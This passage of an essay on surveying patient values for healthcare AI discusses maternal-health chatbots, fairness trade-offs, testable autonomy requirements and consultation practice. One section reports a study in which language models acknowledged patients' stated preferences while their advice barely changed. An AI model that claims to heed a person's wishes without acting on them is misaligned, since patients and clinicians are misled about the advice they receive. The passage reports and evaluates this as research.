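| Know the politics of measurement | Someone uses pregnancy data to prosecute a woman or set her insurance premium | Privacy, in part |
| Learn from maternal health traditions and communities | Developers ignore what midwives and mothers already know | None |
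| Support the whole person | A tool improves a medical outcome but makes the experience of birth worse | Social good, loosely |
| Protect all groups | Some women get worse answers or worse care | Fairness, inclusiveness or solidarity |
| Hold onto the human | Care loses empathy and personal relationships | Dignity, loosely |
| Include the voices of people seeking care | Developers design for patients without consulting them | Inclusiveness, in part |
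| Centre the birthing person's autonomy | Software makes decisions for her | Human autonomy |
| Respect and support data sources | Developers use people's birth stories without giving credit | None |

Several of these concern relationships between people, while the list describes qualities of a system, so a chatbot could score well on all twelve values and still put doulas out of work. One healthcare worker wrote that "an AI chatbot can eliminate the need for a Doula". A mother saw the same possibility as a harm, because women might rely on the chatbot and stop seeking professional help.

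The discussion also shows that people can use a word on the list in a different sense. On the list, transparency means decisions that people can understand, but another healthcare worker wanted these tools to "have transparency for its sourcing of data". Healthcare workers chose transparency more often than the other two cohorts did, and some of them may have been asking for references.

But the nine principles don't show what participants cared about most. Antoniak and colleagues also drew on the survey results, earlier research and, to introduce the principle about power, an argument from a book on feminist data science. They don't report how many people raised each theme. None of the nine headings mentions safety or privacy, although these were the two most popular choices in the survey. Open discussion is good at finding values that a list leaves out, but a value's absence from the themes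 doesn't show that participants consider it unimportant.

Interviews leave more room to find out what someone means. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023) report on interviews with 17 people in England who were pregnant or had given birth in the previous two years. The interviews were about OxSys, a tool that would estimate the risk to a baby during labour from its heart rate, the mother's contractions and other clinical information. None of the participants had used it. The interviewer began with a vague description that left out who was developing the tool and where its data came from, to see whether people would ask, and raised these points later if they didn't.

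Participants generally trusted universities more than private companies to develop such a tool, and wanted a health professional to make the final decision. Several worried that the data might not represent Black and minority ethnic mothers, who have worse outcomes in Britain as well. One white participant said her concern was "not for myself, but for others".

Dlugatch and colleagues interpret this concern as a desire for equity and solidarity. This is reasonable, but none of the participants they quote uses the word "solidarity". Given the list of twelve values, the same woman could have ticked fairness or inclusiveness. The interviews are therefore good evidence that some parents care whether a tool works for everyone, but much weaker evidence that they would choose solidarity from a list.

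The interviewer came from the University of Oxford, where the tool was being developed, and this may have influenced the answers about universities. One mother contrasted Google with "university researchers like yourself". The researchers also didn't record participants' ethnicity, age or education, so nobody can tell whether minority ethnic parents raised different concerns.

The Welsh survey allows the most direct comparison, because the same 309 people ranked ten principles and described barriers to healthcare AI in their own words. The environment ranked last in every group, and nobody named it as their main barrier. The rankings and the descriptions also roughly match on harm, since people ranked beneficence and non-maleficence highest and most often named unintended or negative consequences as the main barrier.

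The ranking and the barriers people named match less closely on personal care. Dignity, the closest of the ten principles to personal care, came fifth among health professionals and sixth among the public. But the erosion of person-centred care was one of the three most common barriers in both groups when the researchers counted all the answers, and the most common among opponents of AI. A hospital that read only the ranking might not have realised how much this worried people. Dignity and person-centred care aren't the same thing, so the respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent.

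The free-text counts also have weaknesses. The question was about barriers to adoption, and a person can value something without thinking that its absence would stop a hospital from buying software. One researcher sorted all the answers into themes, starting from a set that software had suggested, and a second researcher checked a fifth of the answers. Other themes could have produced a different top three.

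### Four explanations for a low rank

A value may rank low because people don't care about it. They may instead not know the word, see another item that covers the same concern, or take the value for granted. Each explanation calls for a different response, so a team should try to find out which is right before it drops a value.

Environmental impact most likely ranked low in Wales because people considered it a low priority. The term is familiar, and the free-text answers agree with the ranking. But the survey shows only that people put other things first when thinking about healthcare AI. Asking them to rate each value separately would show whether they consider the environment unimportant.

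Solidarity is harder to explain. Many people may not know the word, or may know it from trade unions and politics. Jakesch and colleagues replaced "beneficence" and "non-maleficence" after their pilots but kept "solidarity", so presumably enough people said they understood the explanation. They may still have understood it in different ways.

Overlap between values could also lower solidarity's count, since people who want a system to work for everyone can tick fairness or inclusiveness instead. But this can't be the whole explanation in Wales. If people had put their concern for equality under fairness, fairness should have ranked high, and it wasn't in the top four for either the public or the professionals. Among members of the public who opposed AI, fairness came second from last. Solidarity also wasn't unpopular with everyone, since members of the public who were uncertain about AI ranked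 it above fairness, transparency and dignity.

Another result from Wales seems to support the idea that the indifference is real. Pruski and colleagues asked the public to rank five things that would make AI more acceptable. Knowing that the technology worked for people of a similar background was one of the two lowest. The items were in plain language, so an unfamiliar word can't explain the low ranking. However, 90% of the public respondents were white, and many may have assumed that any tool in use would work for people like them.

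Several parents in the English interviews said that if a tool was already in everyday use in the National Health Service, they would take it for granted that someone had shown it to be beneficial. One added that this was "maybe naively". Someone who assumes this could leave safety off her list because she thinks the hospital has dealt with it. Dlugatch and colleagues also suggest that the parents' concern for others may reflect a health service that treats everyone. Taking solidarity for granted is a less convincing explanation for its last place in the American study, because the United States has no such service.

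A few extra questions would help separate the four explanations. Suppose 10 of 100 people tick solidarity. The researcher then describes a pregnancy chatbot that gives worse answers to women who speak little English, and asks whether a clinic should use it. If 85 people see no problem, the low rank probably reflects indifference. If 80 object, the low rank doesn't reflect indifference, and the researcher can ask those who didn't tick solidarity which value the chatbot violates and why they left solidarity out.

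| Answer from someone who objects but didn't tick solidarity | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "That's unfair", and she ticked fairness | Overlap |
| She can't explain what solidarity means, or explains it as something else | Unfamiliar word |
| She explains it correctly, but assumed that any clinic would check | Taken for granted |
| She explains it correctly, but five other values mattered more | Lower priority, without indifference |

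People aren't always good at explaining their own choices, so random assignment gives stronger evidence than asking them. To test whether solidarity was unpopular because the word is unfamiliar, half the participants could see "solidarity" and the other half "works as well for people who are poor or speak little English". To test whether it was unpopular because it overlaps with fairness and inclusiveness, half could get a list without those two values. A shorter list makes every remaining value more likely to be chosen, so overlap would be a convincing explanation only if solidarity rose more than other unpopular values, such as sustainability.

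To test whether people take solidarity for granted, the researcher could tell one group that nobody has checked how well the chatbot works for different groups of people, and tell a second group nothing about this. If more people in the first group tick solidarity, the second group may have been assuming that someone had checked. The warning could also raise the number just by drawing attention to the problem, so a third group should read an equally prominent statement that the developers have checked and found no difference. If solidarity rises only in the group that read the warning, attention alone is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a rise from 10% to 25% would take about 100 people in each group, more than three times the size of either online cohort in the maternal health study.

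## Turning value priorities into design decisions

A hospital that has surveyed its patients and checked their answers may know quite well what they care about, but it can't decide what to build from their ranking of values alone.

### From what people prefer to what a clinic ought to do

A survey showing that most patients at a clinic put safety ahead of autonomy doesn't by itself establish that the clinic's chatbot should do the same. That conclusion also needs a moral premise, such as that the clinic ought to build whatever most of its patients prefer. A second survey couldn't prove that premise, because it would show only how many people agree with it. Jakesch and colleagues warn that even a consensus may not justify a requirement in a particular setting.

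The missing premise is more convincing for some decisions than for others. If patients choose between long and short replies, they will mostly live with the result themselves, so following the majority seems reasonable. But if they choose whether the clinic should pay for a good Spanish version, an English-speaking majority is deciding what Spanish speakers will get.

Legal duties don't depend on how people rank values. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) lists the rights to see, correct and erase one's own data among its privacy criteria, drawing partly on European data protection law. A hospital in the European Union would have to honour those rights even if every patient ranked privacy last.

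Averages can also hide a minority's priorities. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 American crowdworkers to choose twenty times between two invented models for matching people to jobs. Each screen showed ten applicants' race and expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and what each model predicted. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave to four accuracy measures and three fairness measures, then sorted people into five clusters. The two largest clusters, with 745 people (89%), showed no particular preference on the fairness measures. The other 92 people did, but they disagreed with one another. For example, a cluster of 22 favoured similar selection rates for Black and white applicants, while a cluster of 41 gave that measure little importance and favoured selecting people with high expertise.

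Yokota and Nakao warn that averaging such answers could marginalise the minority. If 90 patients give a Spanish version no points out of ten and 10 patients give it all ten, its average is 1, and a team that funds only features averaging 2 or more will drop it. This arithmetic holds whatever the survey found. The survey itself had an unusual sample, with almost 95% of participants saying they had built a machine-learning model, and twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights per person.

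An earlier online survey used rankings instead. Researchers randomly assigned 739 crowdworkers to one of four stakeholder roles and asked them each to rank five machine-learning models by their accuracy and fairness measures. Participants' priorities matched what their roles required, but telling people about the other three stakeholders did not change those priorities. This method avoids the need to bring four groups together, but a crowdworker playing a role may not want what someone actually in that role wants. If people keep their priorities after learning about everyone else's, somebody also still has to choose between them.

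Even if survey results can't determine what developers should do, Jakesch and colleagues argue that they can bring developers' unspoken value judgments into the open. They call their approach a "values lever", a term from earlier research for a process that gets people to debate such judgments and write them down. Their proposal that developers should justify going against a widely held preference has the same purpose.

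Suppose most patients put privacy ahead of performance, but a clinic wants to keep chatbot conversations for 30 days. The clinic could explain that midwives need the conversations to find dangerous advice, that deleting them after a day would leave too little time, and that it will review the rule in six months. Patients could then object to a specific reason, for example by asking why midwives can't check a sample of conversations within 24 hours.

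The weakness of this proposal is that people can write a justification for almost anything, so it needs a reader with the power to reject bad ones. Developers also need support from their employers. *It is currently hodgepodge* (Varanasi and Goyal, 2023) reports interviews with 23 people in 10 organisations who were trying to build AI products responsibly. The interviews showed that organisational structures burdened people in different roles and kept them from upholding responsible AI values, especially when those values conflicted. The interviewees had developed ten kinds of values lever to cope. An engineer who gets no extra time to justify a decision to a manager who only wants the product released will probably write very little.

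### One value, incompatible features

A team that agrees to put fairness first still has to decide what the system will do, because two kinds of fairness can lead to opposite decisions. Nakao and Yokota (2023), in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions*, distinguish individual fairness, which treats people with the same ability or condition the same way, from group fairness, which requires equal acceptance rates or equal accuracy across groups.

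Supporters of two different design rules could both say that they had put fairness first. Suppose a pregnancy chatbot chooses which women get a call from a nurse, and the nurses can make 45 calls a day. Forty of the 200 English speakers who use it have three recorded warning signs, as do five of the 50 Spanish speakers. Calling everyone with three signs uses all 45 calls and treats identical records the same way, but it reaches 20% of the English speakers and only 10% of the Spanish speakers. Calling 18% of each group would reach 36 English speakers and nine Spanish speakers, but four English speakers with three signs would lose their calls to four Spanish speakers with fewer.

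It would help to know why the chatbot records fewer signs for Spanish speakers. If they are less ill, calling the women with three signs looks better. If the chatbot misses symptoms that women describe in Spanish, women with identical records may not be equally ill, and the first step should be to fix the Spanish version. A survey of values can't show which explanation is right.

People's jobs may also affect what they mean by fairness. Nakao and Yokota report on workshops at a bank in which data scientists seemed to consider decisions fair if they were free of discriminatory bias, while loan officers wanted decisions that matched their own intuition. Both groups could therefore choose "fairness" on a survey and still reject software built to the other's definition.

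Features that serve different values can also conflict. Yurrita and colleagues arranged values for algorithms in a circle modelled on Schwartz's. They put privacy opposite explainability because some methods explain a decision by comparing the person with people in the training data, which can expose those people's information. The circle is useful for finding conflicts early, but the researchers built it from published guidelines and literature, so it isn't evidence of how patients see these values.

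### Working human autonomy through to a test

A value requirement is a concrete feature or rule meant to put a value into practice. To derive these requirements, Yurrita and colleagues first break each value into criteria, then list what would show that a system meets them. This can be a number, a working practice, or a document that tells people how they can use the system. Their criteria for human agency include respect for people's power to decide and a way to opt out of an automated decision. Their criteria for human control include review by a person.

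The survey's definition of human autonomy includes having choices and control over one's life, which fits these criteria well. For a pregnancy chatbot, these criteria could become three requirements, whose pass marks are invented here.

| Requirement | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the chatbot tells each woman that it is software and that she can get care without it | After a first conversation, ask 60 women whether they were talking to a person and whether they had to use the chatbot | At least 57 answer both questions correctly |
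| Choice of options: when several courses are medically reasonable, the reply gives each one with its risks and benefits, including waiting or declining | Midwives list the reasonable options for 100 questions, then compare the replies with their lists | At least 95 replies include every option |
| Route to a clinician: a woman can ask for a person at any point without giving a reason | Testers make 300 requests at different hours, in English and Spanish | At least 294 reach a clinician within ten minutes, with similar results in both languages |

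Each test measures what happens to the woman, because a feature can exist without working. A button marked "speak to a midwife" gives her no control if nobody answers at night. Even if 50 requests all succeed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%. It takes about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The pass marks are also value judgments. A pass mark of 95 out of 100 means accepting that five replies may leave out an option, and the harm depends on which option is missing. A chatbot that omits one type of pain relief is less worrying than one that never tells a woman she may decline an induction. The team should set the marks before testing, ideally with patients, and treat some omissions as failures however rare they are.

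The requirements also need exceptions. A woman with a severe headache and blurred vision should hear that she needs urgent care before any discussion of options. Another woman may find a long list exhausting and ask for one clear recommendation. Giving her a short answer respects her autonomy, as long as she can easily ask for the rest.

### Eighteen requirements for a chatbot for older people

In a Dutch project, several people worked together to turn value priorities into design decisions. *Welzijn.AI* (van Dijk, Lefebvre and Spruit, 2025) describes the project's voice chatbot, which asks older people about their mobility, self-care, daily activities, pain and mood, and turns the answers into scores. The chatbot also analyses their speech for signs of declining mental well-being.

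Four people took part in the session on values. A representative of an association for informal caregivers and a robotics student stood in for informal caregivers, such as relatives. A geriatrics specialist represented professional caregivers, and a computer scientist represented developers. They wrote short stories about how an older person might use the system, and each person divided 100 dollars among the stories. The specialist's story won with 130 dollars. (The three published totals add up to 290 dollars, although four people should have had 400 to spend.)

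In the winning story, Ms A lives alone on the second floor and talks to her robot after her daily walk. One day she is much later than usual because she has spent an hour sitting in front of the stairs, afraid to climb them. The system detects her absence and alerts someone she knows. The four participants agreed that the story involved four core values: autonomy, privacy, living independently, and consent or voluntary use.

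They then listed 18 requirements that would serve these values or resolve conflicts between them. Nine concerned the technology, six its surroundings and three the people using it. Each participant ranked the requirements individually, again by dividing dollars among them. All four participants gave some dollars to safe data storage, a conversation that develops gradually, a help desk, and a session where people could see and practise using the system. This is weak agreement, since one dollar from each participant would have been enough to count.

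The disagreements are more informative. The developer gave nothing to an on-off button, a sturdy portable design or agreements about who can see the data, while at least one caregiver gave much more to each. The developer gave more to safe storage and periodic requests for consent. Only the professional caregiver gave anything to automatic shutdown when several people are in the room. Even the two people representing informal caregivers differed over periodic consent and a publicity campaign.

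An on-off button and a regular request for consent both serve voluntary use, which everyone had accepted as a core value. The participants disagreed about the features only once they had a limited budget. A team that stopped after agreeing on the four values could easily have thought that the developer and the caregivers wanted the same product. But the participants included only one computer scientist and one geriatrics specialist, so the results can't show what either profession generally prefers.

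None of the four took part as an older person who would use the system. Van Dijk and colleagues separately showed a mock-up to 20 people in nursing homes, average age 83, who ranked seven social characteristics for the chatbot. Empathy came first, a distinctive personality second and building trust third. Transparency, illustrated by admitting errors, came sixth. Empathy wasn't among the four core values from the other session, but the tasks differed and the older people couldn't choose privacy or autonomy. Their low ranking of transparency doesn't justify building a chatbot that hides its mistakes.

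Van Dijk and colleagues defend small, quick panels because developers need to consult people many times as a system changes. That is a good reason to keep each session short. The practice sessions and help desk also seem useful, since only 44% of the older people's responses rated the mock-up as comprehensible. But a short session could still have included two or three nursing-home residents, who could have said whether Ms A would want anyone to know she was afraid of the stairs.

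### Testing whether the finished system responds to patients

A team can write good requirements and still build a system that doesn't meet them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether language models that advise doctors change their recommendations when a patient states a preference. Basu started from 98,759 notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but the main experiment used only two cases. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

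Each case appeared in 13 versions. One gave no patient preference. The other 12 each added a sentence stating one, with a version for each side of six issues: autonomy, quality or length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural or conventional treatment. For example, in one version the patient preferred "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller". Four models answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials. They also rated how aggressive each of their recommendations was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

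The main measure was how much this score changed from the version with no preference, divided by 4, the largest possible change on the scale. Basu also counted how often the score moved in the expected direction for the eight preferences that should clearly raise or lower it.

| Model | Score with no stated preference | Average change, as a share of 4 points | Moved in the expected direction, of 8 |
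|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 16% | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 18% | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 13% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 27% | 8 |

In every usable trial with a stated preference, the models' output included a statement that the preference had been acknowledged, yet the advice shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. The article's figure of 3% to 7% of the maximum results from dividing by 4 twice; the correct range is 13% to 27%. This correction weakens the finding, but acknowledging a patient's wishes is still poor evidence that the advice has changed. Advice also varied by model when patients stated no preference, with GPT-5.2 starting 1.5 points higher than Claude or Gemini.

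A small change can be appropriate. Claude started at 2, so it could fall by only one point for a patient who wanted the safest option, and it fell by half a point. For a patient willing to take more risk, it could rise by three points and rose by two. GPT-5.2 started higher and changed more for the cautious patient. Dividing every change by 4 doesn't account for how far a model could move. If the original recommendation already suited a cautious patient, leaving it unchanged was the right response.

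The result for autonomy shows why a measure has to fit its requirement. Autonomy produced the smallest average change, 9%, but a patient who asks to hear all the options isn't asking for more or less aggressive treatment. Basu recognises this and leaves autonomy out of the count of expected directions. The models' responses also included the number of options presented, which would have been a better outcome to analyse.

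Basu then used the heart case to test six ways of improving GPT-5.2's responses. Asking the model to score each option against several criteria, or to state its own default tendencies first, raised the number of expected movements from four to five out of eight. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering did not help. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with one case and one answer per version, the experiment could have detected only large improvements. The models also generated the aggressiveness scores, and no doctors checked them.

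The same basic design would suit a pregnancy chatbot, with more cases and several answers collected for each question. The team could write 30 questions about induction and give each one three endings: the woman wants to wait for labour, she wants an induction soon, or she states no preference. Midwives who can't see the endings would judge the replies. The emphasis and the suggested next step should change with her preference, but the stated risks should stay the same. If the chatbot made waiting sound safer because a woman wanted to wait, she would be deciding with worse information. The team should repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

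### When consultation only lends approval

Consultation can make a decision look legitimate after it has been made. A hospital that has already signed a chatbot contract can still survey patients, publish the results and announce that it listened. A list of popular values makes this easy, because almost any design serves one of them. The hospital could cite votes for safety to justify keeping every conversation, or votes for privacy to justify deleting them all.

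The choice of question can have the same effect. Participants in the Dutch value session were asked how to build a monitoring system well, so they had little opportunity to say that older people might prefer more visits. One expert in the project's separate interviews did object that it offered "yet another solution instead of recognizing a problem". To their credit, Van Dijk and colleagues published this criticism, but they don't report which of the 18 requirements the team adopted or whether any objection changed the plan.

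There are good reasons to consult people about a limited question, provided that the organisers are honest about the limits. If patients refuse to take part, developers will still make the decisions, with even less information about the people affected. Even a narrow consultation can change things that matter, such as whether a partner can read a woman's messages on a shared phone. Published results also give patients something to cite when a hospital ignores them. Some critics may still conclude that people should refuse, and Pruski and colleagues suggested that some sceptics in Wales may have stayed away from their survey for this reason.

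Organisers should state beforehand what the results can change. A clinic might say that it has decided to offer a chatbot and keep its telephone line, but hasn't decided how long to store conversations, whether the chatbot may book appointments, or which languages it must handle before launch. If the clinic hasn't signed a contract, "no chatbot" should be one of the options. The clinic could also commit to a rule, such as delaying the launch if more than a quarter of any patient group say they would avoid care because of the chatbot. If the groups are small, two or three people could trigger such a rule by chance, so it may be wiser to promise to investigate and reply publicly.

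Afterwards, the clinic should tell participants what it did, listing each main request, the decision, the reason and the person responsible. For example, it might report that patients asked for conversations to be deleted after a day, that it chose seven days so that midwives could check for dangerous advice, and that patients can delete their own sooner. If the consultation changed nothing, the clinic should admit it, so that people can decide whether the next consultation is worth their time.
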